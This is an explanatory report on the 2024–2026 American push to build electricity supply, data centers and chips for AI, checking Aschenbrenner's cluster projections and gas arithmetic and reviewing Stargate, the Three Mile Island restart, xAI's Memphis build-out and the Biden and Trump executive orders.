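# The US push to build power, data centers and chips for AI, 2024–2025

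## The 2024 argument that electricity would limit AI

In 2024 and 2025, a loose group of forecasters, AI companies and US officials argued that the country that could build data centers fastest, with the power and chips they need, would lead the race to develop artificial intelligence. Outside observers sometimes call the push for this construction "hardware and energy accelerationism", a name its supporters generally did not use.

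The argument starts from the computation needed to train AI models, which has increased greatly with each generation. Developers train each model on a training cluster, a large set of AI chips linked so that they work on one model together. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI and the electric utilities' research institute, EPRI, estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year. More efficient chips and longer runs absorb part of that growth, but the rest requires more chips, so the power that the largest runs draw has grown about 2.2 times a year. Developers cannot keep lengthening the runs. *Compute in America* (2024), a series by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculates that a developer whose run lasts beyond about 14 months would have done better to start later, with better hardware and software.

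One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor or, according to EPRI, the electricity use of some 800,000 homes. American utilities had little recent experience adding power supply. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), electricity demand grew 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, then 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, with data centers driving the rise.

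A company that wants a gigawatt can sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a power plant's output, but the electricity may still have to reach its data center over the shared grid. That requires interconnection, the approval and physical work needed to connect a large user or a new power plant to the grid. By 2025, the wait for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, had reached up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published that year by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Federal law can add to the delay, because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to review the environmental effects of their major actions, such as issuing permits for power lines across federal land.

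The argument drew support from companies, a think tank and two presidents. Microsoft agreed with Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Dominion, Northern Virginia's utility, planned 6 GW of gas and 12 GW of solar by 2039. CSIS called electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing capacity, and Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump each signed orders to speed construction.

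### From 10 megawatts to 100 gigawatts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument at length in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, an online essay about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. He later had a financial interest in the argument through his investment fund. When Goldman (2026) wrote *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell maker. The fund has since sold its Bloom common stock but kept call options on 1.4 million shares, according to the November filing described in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026).

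The essay's chapter on power and chips, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, is based on a table of the largest training cluster in each period. The table lists cluster size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | about 10,000 | 10 MW | $500 million | 10,000 homes |
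| 2024 | about 100,000 | 100 MW | billions | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | about 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions | the Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | about 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | about 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion | over 20% of US electricity |

Aschenbrenner began with the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and assumed that training computation would keep growing about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years. For power, he used a flat 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The chip alone draws 700 watts, and SemiAnalysis put the figure at 1,400 watts including cooling, networking and storage. Aschenbrenner used a lower figure than SemiAnalysis because he expected limited efficiency gains.

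A hundred million chips at 1 kilowatt each draw 100 GW. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* explains that data centers run around the clock, as close to full capacity as their owners can manage. It is therefore fair to multiply by all 8,760 hours of the year, which gives 876 terawatt-hours. That is about 21% of the 4,250 terawatt-hours that Aschenbrenner took as annual US output, and 20% of the almost 4,390 that EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives for 2026. These figures cover a single cluster, and he expected several companies to build giant clusters at once and most chips to go into inference, the running of finished models for customers.

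The early rows held up reasonably well. Epoch AI has counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW at an Amazon site built for Anthropic, against Aschenbrenner's million and 1 GW for 2026. The 2030 row is much less reliable because he assumed a flat kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Over six years that is a factor of 7.5, which would cut the 100 GW to around 13. Epoch AI's forecast for the largest training runs in 2030 is 4 to 16 GW, even though it assumed faster growth in computation than Aschenbrenner did. IFP, which shared his alarm about American power, expected about 5 GW. He thought that if efficiency jumped, developers would draw the same power and do more computing with it. That may be so, but then the 100 GW is a guess about how much companies will spend and no longer follows from the training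 trend he set out to extend. The flat kilowatt also fits poorly with his cost column, where he did assume that a dollar would buy about 35% more computing each year.

He argued that money was not holding AI developers back. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024, and he expected each tenfold increase in investment to keep paying for the next. Total AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027 would be about 3% of US GDP. The Apollo and Manhattan programs each peaked at 0.4%, but British railway investors in the 1840s spent a cumulative 40% of their country's GDP in a decade. He said developers could not find enough electricity, and that "Where do I find 10GW?" was a favorite topic of conversation in San Francisco.

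### The gas arithmetic

Aschenbrenner proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. By his figures, that was enough to run just under 150 GW of simple generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine. He wrote that the 100 GW cluster would require about 1,200 new wells. One rig drills roughly three wells a month, so the 40 rigs then working in the Marcellus could drill them in ten months.

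His count of 1,200 wells does not follow from the rates in his footnotes. A 100 GW cluster uses 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours a day. At 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot, that takes about 18.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, half of what the Marcellus and Utica were producing. A new well yields about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so the cluster would need 1,850 wells, which the 40 rigs would take a little over 15 months to drill. His Pennsylvania figures do not give 1,200 either. They imply 1,440 wells with combined-cycle plants and 2,400 with generators.

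A second footnote contains a larger error. Aschenbrenner estimated that replacing exhausted wells would take two new wells a month, which a single rig could drill. But he also gave a well's lifetime output as 20 billion cubic feet, and the cluster would burn nearly that much gas every day. Replacement would therefore take about 28 new wells a month, drilled by nine rigs, for as long as the cluster ran.

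These mistakes don't make the plan unworkable. Fifteen months is much less than the six years he allowed, and the Marcellus had about 80 working rigs as recently as 2019, so adding 40 would only return it to an earlier level. His case for a smaller, 10 GW cluster also still holds, because it would need only about 185 wells.

He said that turbines were the harder part. He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost $100 billion, at just under $1,000 a kilowatt, and that a combined-cycle plant would take about two years to build. A year later, CSIS found that the big manufacturers had orders booked past 2028, so a project ordering its turbines in 2025 was unlikely to produce power before 2030. The wait for turbines is a much bigger threat to a 2030 cluster than the need to drill 650 extra wells.

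### Why he ranked chips second

Aschenbrenner thought chips were probably a smaller constraint than power, though most people who worried about AI's supplies in 2024 worried about chips. This was partly because AI chips made up less than 10% of the leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. He estimated that TSMC produced about 400,000 leading-edge wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month, each enough for about 35 H100s. That comes to 168 million H100s a year, more than the 2030 cluster would hold. A buyer with enough money could outbid phone makers for this existing capacity.

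The same switch of wafers from smartphones to AI explains why electricity would run short first. Smartphones took close to half of leading-edge chips, and a phone's processor is idle most of the time. AI chips made from those wafers would run near full power all day, so electricity demand would rise sharply before anyone built a new chip factory.

Aschenbrenner's wider projections give less support for ranking power ahead of chips as the main constraint. He projected that in 2030 AI worldwide would use as much electricity as the whole United States was generating when he wrote, and four times TSMC's leading-edge capacity at that time. By those figures, the shortfall in chips is larger. Power ranks first only when judged by how fast each industry had been growing. TSMC had roughly doubled in five years, while US generation had risen barely 5% in ten. Even so, TSMC would have to expand at least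 twice as fast as before and build dozens of plants at around $20 billion each, and Aschenbrenner doubted that the company believed enough in AI's growth to try.

He thought the main near-term limits on making more AI processors were advanced packaging, the step that connects a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Both are more specialized to AI than ordinary chip production, so there was less spare capacity to take over. He considered them comparatively easy to expand, and pointed to the packaging plants TSMC was building from scratch that year.

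IFP listed the same two shortages, packaging and memory, but said they hold back data centers everywhere in the world. It identified scarce power as the main technological barrier to building them in the United States in particular, so power affected where the clusters would go. This distinction supports the argument better than his ranking does.

### Keeping the clusters out of the Gulf

Aschenbrenner feared that AI data centers would go to the Middle East, where governments were offering land, money and what he called "boundless power". His evidence was partly rumor, including talk of a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait. IFP's evidence was firmer. It cited Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to build data centers in the region. IFP also estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while all American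 generation was forecast to grow by 30 GW.

Aschenbrenner objected to building data centers in the Gulf because the US could lose control of the AI. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Physical access to a data center makes copying easier, and he worried that stolen weights would end up in China. A host government could also seize the data center at a tense moment and run the AI itself, or use the threat of seizure to get its way. He compared this to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. Foreign chip factories troubled him less. He wrote that having them abroad was like having uranium deposits abroad, while putting an AGI data center abroad was like storing nuclear weapons there. He was content for Japan and South Korea to make more of the chips.

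The analogy is convincing only to readers who already accept that AGI would matter as much as nuclear weapons and that the United States is in a race to build it, which critics of the build-out dispute. Putting the clusters in America would also protect them less than he implied. IFP wanted them there too, but warned that developers and data center operators in the country were poorly equipped to stop sophisticated thieves, and that new construction would achieve little until this changed.

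Aschenbrenner based his demands on national security, and he called the barriers to building at home "entirely self-made". He said he would have preferred clean energy, but he wanted the country to burn gas despite the climate commitments of the government and of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Failing that, he asked for deregulation broad enough to allow large solar, battery, geothermal and small-reactor projects. He wanted exemptions from NEPA, the power to override utility regulation, and federal help with land and rights of way. He also wanted federal reform of transmission-line permits and of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission.

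An exemption from NEPA could allow a transmission line across federal land to be built years sooner, but it would not help a developer waiting for a turbine. IFP estimated the delays for new transmission lines and for connecting power plants to the grid at ten years. It concluded that the most viable near-term option was to bypass the grid by generating power at the data center, at first mostly from gas.

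Aschenbrenner wrote in parentheses that AGI would "pretty likely" take only a $100 billion cluster, or less. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or for AGI if it proved harder to build than he expected. A $100 billion cluster corresponds roughly to the 2028 row of his table, at 10 GW. Over a year it would use 88 terawatt-hours, about 2% of American electricity. That is an enormous load for one site, but meeting it would not require the country to remake its power supply, as a 100 GW cluster might.

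He put the other large qualification in a footnote. If developers could split a training run among 100 locations, he wrote, the power would be much easier to find. The run would need the same total power, but each site would need only one reactor's worth of electricity instead of a hundred. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, IFP noted. Greater distances make this harder, because the chips must keep exchanging data and a delay in one place holds up the whole run.

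## Was electricity the limit? Calculations, contracts and building sites

A split training run looks more practical than Aschenbrenner's footnote suggested. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a 10 GW run divided among data centers next to 23 existing gas plants between Illinois and Georgia. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW to spare because the grid needs the plant mostly at hours of peak demand. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most to spare, produces only 2% of what it could in a year.

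Every site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of each batch of training data. The sites would then pool their results and update all the copies before starting the next batch. Epoch AI assumed a very large model and 1.8 million updates in 100 days, which leaves just under five seconds per batch. It allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that splitting the run would add at most 5% to the training time. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to cross 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Moving the data in the rest of the quarter-second would require 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

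The calculation is weaker on power. The grid needs these plants at peak hours, and Epoch AI conceded that these particular plants probably could not supply that much to data centers. Data centers beside them would have to cut their use at those times. Epoch AI cited Norris and colleagues, who found that the existing grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if they cut back for about 22 hours a year. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they could find the power, because a long network needs more permits and has more points of failure. It concluded that power is a major challenge but unlikely to slow AI's growth much.

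Developers can also pay to get power sooner. Generation accounts for only about 7% of a data center's cost, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel co-wrote. Chips account for most of the rest and lose nearly all their value in about three years, so leaving them idle is expensive. A developer might sensibly pay double for generation to get it sooner.

Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis report, estimate that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion a year in revenue per gigawatt. Opening 400 MW six months early therefore brings in 0.4 × 0.5 × $10–12 billion, or $2.0–2.4 billion. At their price of $1,700–2,000 a kilowatt for turbines adapted from jet engines, 400 MW of on-site generation costs $680–800 million, so the extra revenue would cover it at least two and a half times. The operator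 still has to pay for chips and fuel, but the gap explains why developers accept on-site power that often costs much more than grid power. However, most of these turbines take a year and a half to three years to arrive, and manufacturers that nearly went bankrupt after overexpanding in the early 2000s are slow to build factories.

### Forecasts of national demand

Forecasts start from conflicting estimates of AI's power capacity in 2025. Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Modern Power Systems reported that Epoch AI and EPRI put US AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025, possibly rising above 50 GW by 2030. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives about 30 GW for the whole world at the end of 2025. If both figures are right, the United States had only about a sixth of the total, which is hard to believe because it has the most large AI sites.

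The forecasts disagree partly because they use different methods. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory works from equipment shipments, so its forecast depends on how many AI chips it assumes. EPRI's 2026 forecast starts from existing and announced construction, so it depends on how many projects developers finish.

Total electricity use is rising more slowly than the AI forecasts might suggest. EIA expects it to grow from 4,195 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 4,268 in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum. That is 1.7%, or about 8 GW running all year. But some developers may still be unable to get power, because a data center needs it at a particular site. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has the electricity but struggles to deliver it to data centers.

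### A reactor at Three Mile Island

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from Three Mile Island Unit 1, which Exelon had closed in 2019. Unit 2 is the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Constellation, which split off from Exelon in 2022, planned to spend $1.6 billion to restart Unit 1 in 2028 as the Crane Clean Energy Center. For 835 MW, that is about $1,900 a kilowatt, within SemiAnalysis's price range for on-site turbines. The power will reach Microsoft through the shared grid.

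Constellation later brought the planned restart forward to 2027, and in 2025 the Department of Energy lent it $1 billion. PJM, the regional grid operator, agreed to reconnect the reactor from 2027 but found that the transmission upgrades needed to deliver all its power could take until after 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

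Constellation found a way around this at Eddystone, another Pennsylvania plant. Two units there were due to close in 2025, but the energy secretary ordered them to stay open. The units held 760 MW of capacity rights, which let a plant sell PJM a commitment to supply power when the grid needs it. On June 1, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission allowed Constellation to transfer those rights to Crane, where they cover 91% of the reactor's output. The Eddystone units can still generate power, but they can no longer sell that commitment. The commission said only that the transfer could "potentially" help Crane reach full operation before the end of 2030.

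A change on paper may therefore do what construction could not do in time, which suggests that both grid rules and a shortage of wires were holding the reactor back. Few developers will have an old plant nearby with spare rights.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review of the Crane restart in September 2026 and found no significant impact. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) also reports that Constellation has asked the commission to approve an exemption and three license amendments. Constellation says it is ahead of schedule to restart the plant in 2027. According to Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after decommissioning began. Palisades in Michigan, the furthest along of three American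 restarts, began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused after a fuel assembly tilted. Together the three would supply 2.25 GW, about as much as the largest planned Stargate site would use.

### Stargate and xAI

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank launched Stargate in January 2025 and pledged to spend $500 billion on 10 GW of American data centers within four years. That September, OpenAI (2025) counted nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and expected to secure all 10 GW by the end of the year. By April 2026, it said it had passed 10 GW, adding more than 3 GW in 90 days, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem*.

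Those figures count capacity that the company had secured, most of which had not yet been built. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey from the same month, found that only one of seven US sites was running, at Abilene, Texas, with about 0.3 GW. Epoch AI had first published 0.6 GW because four of Abilene's eight buildings looked finished in satellite images, which don't reliably show whether the computers inside are on. It lowered the figure after Oracle posted that 200 MW of computing equipment was operating, which comes to about 0.3 GW with cooling and other uses.

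| Stargate site | Planned power | Main planned source |
|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site, type not known |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid |

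Abilene has since grown quickly. Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by November 1, which would complete the planned 1.2 GW at a cost of about $31 billion. No company has confirmed that date, which Epoch AI estimated by comparing Building 8's progress with Building 3's, assuming that Building 3 started in April. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, which would put the last buildings in late November. The next site, in Shackelford County, had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

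OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and moved that capacity to other locations. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so a lack of power there probably wasn't the reason.

At least three of the sites use on-site gas power to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but this can also be delayed. Pandey and colleagues report that permitting for on-site power held up one of the gigawatt-scale Stargate sites, and that air permits can take a year or more even in Texas.

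Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, showed how fast a developer could build without the grid. In 2024 it built a 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis in four months, powered by truck-mounted gas turbines and engines. By the end of 2025 it had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the NAACP, accused xAI of running turbines without the required air permits. The county approved permits for 15 turbines that July. For a larger power plant, xAI went to neighboring Mississippi, which Pandey and colleagues say was quicker than Tennessee to allow it.

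### Scoring the 2024 table

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 of a million H100-equivalents on 1 GW has proved accurate. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site, had 1.48 million H100-equivalents and Abilene had 1.02 million. The computing equipment at the two sites can draw 1.25 GW and 0.82 GW, respectively, and cooling and other uses add 20–50%. However, Aschenbrenner was describing a single training cluster, while Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one data center whether or not a network links them.

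The 2028 row, with 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW, looks too high for any single site. The largest Stargate site should have about 4.6 million on 2.2 GW. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would grow from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 10 million around May 2028. But the largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have only 3.7 million, which implies a doubling time of about ten months. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so there is little time left to start a site big enough to match the 2028 row.

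Aschenbrenner's power figure will probably be further off than his chip figure. The New Mexico site's plan implies 0.48 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about half of what he assumed. At that rate, 10 million H100-equivalents would need roughly 5 GW. But the rate is a forecast, because Epoch AI calculated the site's computing capacity from its planned power and the trend in chip efficiency. At Abilene, where the developer disclosed the number of chips, the rate is about 1.2 kilowatts.

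The seven Stargate sites together would have more than 9 GW of power and the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s. That is close to the power of the long-distance network Epoch AI designed, and twice its computing capacity. OpenAI would need a similar network to use all seven sites for one training run.

### What held projects back in 2026

Power equipment and grid connections are the best-documented causes of delay. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation. The paper attributes this to power hardware, especially transformers, whose delivery times have grown from 24–30 months to four or five years. AEP Ohio, a utility, has paused all new data center connections. In Texas, Pandey and colleagues found that developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, while approvals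 over a year totaled barely more than one gigawatt.

Those requests exaggerate real demand, because developers apply to several utilities for the same project. In mid-2024, AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and for 68% of them the developer did not control the land. On-site gas has not fully solved the problem either. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* uses satellite tracking to show that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. One difficulty is that AI data centers' power use swings rapidly.

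Finance was probably not the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing or reserves. But in August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth in computing.

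There is less evidence on chips and memory. In Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov's model of American AI output, the number of chips in use was the limit at 2024 levels, and there was enough electricity for about 350 times as much output. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) reports that power becomes the limit by 2028 in the same model. The electricity estimate is a national total, so it gives little indication of whether power was the limit for a developer waiting for a grid connection.

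At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 and the on-site gas plant all looked complete in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the buildings did not begin operating until late May. The delay may have been for installing and testing chips, though satellite images can't rule out a late delivery or an electrical fault.

Power seems to have affected which projects opened on time, and at what cost, more than the size of the largest ones. The record size for a single site kept doubling during the shortages, and Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think." Still, the companies that set the records are the ones that found power, and they might have built more with a better grid. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

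### Efficiency as an alternative to building more

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. Some investors took this as a sign that AI would need fewer chips and power plants. CSIS disagreed, arguing that such jumps were to be expected and were a sign of continued growth. Lovins (2025), an energy-efficiency specialist, warned that a speculative surge could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on unneeded data centers and power supply. He recalled that in 1999 the coal industry had predicted that information technology would need half of America's electricity by 2020.

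So far, efficiency gains have not reduced construction. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Yet the record for computing capacity at one site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the record for power about 2.3-fold. Developers have put the savings into harder tasks and wider use. The 13-fold figure is for cost, which can fall faster than electricity use when chips get cheaper.

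Efficiency gains weaken the claim that the country with the most electricity will keep its lead. If running a model that matches today's best score costs a thirteenth as much a year from now, a rival that can train or copy such a model could offer the same abilities with far fewer data centers. The largest sites would still help a country reach the next level of ability first, but the advantage from each level might last only a year or two.

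## Federal orders on data centers and what came of them

Biden and Trump both wanted AI data centers built quickly in the United States, but they disagreed about what developers should do in return for federal help. Six days before leaving office, Biden offered developers federal land on strict conditions about power, security and model testing. Six months later, Trump withdrew the offer and its conditions and opened federal help to a much wider range of projects.

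### Biden's offer of federal land

*Executive Order 14141*, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, gave the Defense and Energy departments about six weeks to identify at least three sites each, if possible, for "frontier" data centers, meaning ones able to train a model about as good as the best of its time. The departments had until June 30 to choose the companies. Construction was to start by January 2026, and the sites were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so the timetable left no room for delays such as a late transformer delivery.

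The most demanding lease term required a developer to buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use in every hour, from plants that could deliver it to the site. Matching use over a whole year is much easier. A 1 GW data center running constantly uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, which 4 GW of solar panels could produce if they averaged a quarter of their full output, but the data center would still run on other power every night. Hourly matching would force the developer to add a lot of batteries or find a steadier source, such as nuclear or geothermal. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide, so Aschenbrenner's plan to run clusters on Pennsylvania gas would not have qualified without capture equipment.

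Developers also had to pay every cost, including the government's environmental reviews, new transmission lines and market rent for the land. They had to follow federal security standards for their buildings, equipment and model weights, which addressed IFP's warning that American data centers were poorly defended against theft. They also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the AI testing body within the standards agency NIST, to cooperate on evaluating the risks of any model they developed, ran or stored there. (The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.) The order did not require a model to pass these evaluations, and the agreement would not have let officials stop the release of a model they found dangerous.

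Companies could easily avoid the terms. The departments had to impose them only on federal sites, and only as far as their legal authority and the public interest allowed. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land, as xAI had already done in Memphis.

Biden's order was also meant to speed up construction. It called for one broad environmental review that later reviews of individual sites could build on, and for a list of existing water permits that data centers anywhere could use. It also told the Energy Department to consider buying and reselling transformers, which later became some of the scarcest equipment, so that manufacturers would be sure of enough demand to expand.

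### What Trump's order changed

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. Like Biden's order, it promoted the use of federal land, faster reviews and general water permits, but it dropped the terms on evaluating models, protecting their weights and buying clean power.

The new order covers any data center that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI. It also covers much of the supply chain, including gas turbines, coal and nuclear equipment, pipelines, transmission lines, transformers and semiconductors. A project qualifies for help if it has at least $500 million in committed capital spending, adds more than 100 MW of demand, protects national security, or is designated by the secretary of defense, interior, commerce or energy. Every data center the order covers already meets the 100 MW criterion, so the $500 million criterion matters mainly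 for supplier projects, such as a new turbine factory.

The order directed the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. It set no budget, and the support depends on funding from Congress. Biden had expected developers to cover their own costs, though he also asked agencies whether existing loan programs could help.

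Most of the order concerns permits:

- **Categorical exclusions.** An agency can skip a detailed NEPA study for a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. Agencies had ten days to list existing exclusions that could help, and then had to work on new ones. A fiber-optic cable might fit such a category easily. A gigawatt gas plant probably would not.
- **Federal aid.** Agencies should presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give them enough control to require a NEPA review. A $400 million loan for a $1 billion turbine factory would fall under the presumption, and a $600 million loan would not. Neither would the $1 billion federal loan for Crane, measured against Constellation's planned $1.6 billion. A project that also needs a federal permit may still face a review of the permit.
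- **FAST-41.** Under this process, named after a 2015 law, a federal council coordinates the agencies and publishes a timetable for their reviews. The order lets the council list qualifying projects quickly. They still need the same permits.
- **Pollution rules.** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to help speed permits by changing its air, water and waste rules, and had to find polluted sites that developers could reuse.
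- **Wildlife and water.** Agencies would hold one consultation on endangered species for ten years of common construction work. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for work in wetlands and waterways.
- **Federal land.** The Interior and Energy departments had to offer sites to developers, and the Defense Department could lease land on its bases.

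### The infrastructure pillar of the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on the same day. The second of its three pillars is about infrastructure. That pillar starts from a claim similar to Aschenbrenner's, that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid quickly.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the full text, contains many of the same permitting steps as the order and sometimes goes further. It recommends that, if the Army creates a water permit for data centers, builders be able to start without notifying the Army first. For the grid, the plan recommends keeping existing power plants open, getting more electricity through existing transmission routes and paying more attention to when large customers use power. It would give priority to dispatchable power, which operators can turn on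 when they need it, and to newer nuclear and geothermal technology. It would continue funding for American chip factories but remove policy requirements that it describes as unrelated to making chips.

The plan also calls for standards to protect military and intelligence data centers against attacks by the most capable foreign governments. This is the infrastructure pillar's closest equivalent to Biden's security condition, but it doesn't cover the commercial clusters where companies train their leading models. Elsewhere, the plan calls for agencies to work with developers to protect the developers' technology.

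The plan's first pillar supports evaluations and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The third includes testing frontier models for national-security risks. These are real commitments to safety research, but neither the plan nor the order requires companies to take part in this work in order to receive land, permits or money.

### Two data centers compared

Suppose a company wants to build a 500 MW data center with its own gas turbines. If it buys private land with no wetlands, takes no federal money and needs no federal permit, NEPA does not apply, because no federal agency has a decision to make. If it instead leases land from the Energy Department, the lease is a federal decision that may require a review.

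| Source of delay | Private land | Energy Department land |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA review | Nothing to shorten | Biden: a shared review for all sites. Trump: possible exclusions and a published timetable |
| State air permit | Biden: little help. Trump: easier EPA rules, if EPA adopts them | Biden: federal advice to state regulators. Trump: same as on private land |
| Grid connection | Biden: advice to grid operators. Trump: possible aid for new lines | Biden: a search for spare capacity nearby. Trump: same as on private land |
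| Turbine delivery | Biden: no help. Trump: possible aid for factories | Same as on private land |

On the Energy Department site, the company could save a lot of time, since NEPA reviews often take five years or more, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). But under Biden's terms, it would have had to replace its gas turbines with clean power or capture their emissions, which might have taken as long as the time it saved. Trump's order would let it keep the turbines.

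On the private site, the wait for the air permit is probably the only delay that Trump's order could shorten soon. Aid to a turbine factory might eventually shorten the wait for turbines, but a manufacturer would have to build the factory first.

### Why faster permits may have a limited effect

A developer with every permit may still wait years for turbines or a grid connection. Trump's order could also worsen the turbine shortage by favoring generation that needs the scarcest equipment. It lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and other dispatchable sources, but not wind or solar. The Action Plan's grid proposals don't mention wind or solar either, and the plan emphasizes improving existing transmission routes more than building new ones. Solar panels and batteries can't replace every gas plant, but developers can install them without waiting for a gas turbine.

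The administration says the grid has to be reliable as well as larger. The Action Plan calls first for keeping old plants open, then for making better use of existing lines and adding dispatchable power. The Department of Energy (2026) has accordingly kept Indiana coal plants open, citing reliability and electricity costs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also pressed for faster connections to the grid.

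Data centers need power at night and in calm weather, which is a serious argument for dispatchable plants. That argument supports building gas plants more than it supports leaving out wind and solar, which can save fuel and add supply while developers wait for gas turbines. Keeping a coal plant open preserves existing capacity, which can prevent a shortage from getting worse, but it does not add the new gigawatts that AI companies want.

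### Federal sites by late 2026

In July 2026 the Energy Department chose Brookfield, an investment company, to develop a 1.8 GW campus at its site in Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium. NextEra, a power company, plans to build 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. The site already has transmission lines, water and fiber connections, which may save more time than any change to environmental reviews.

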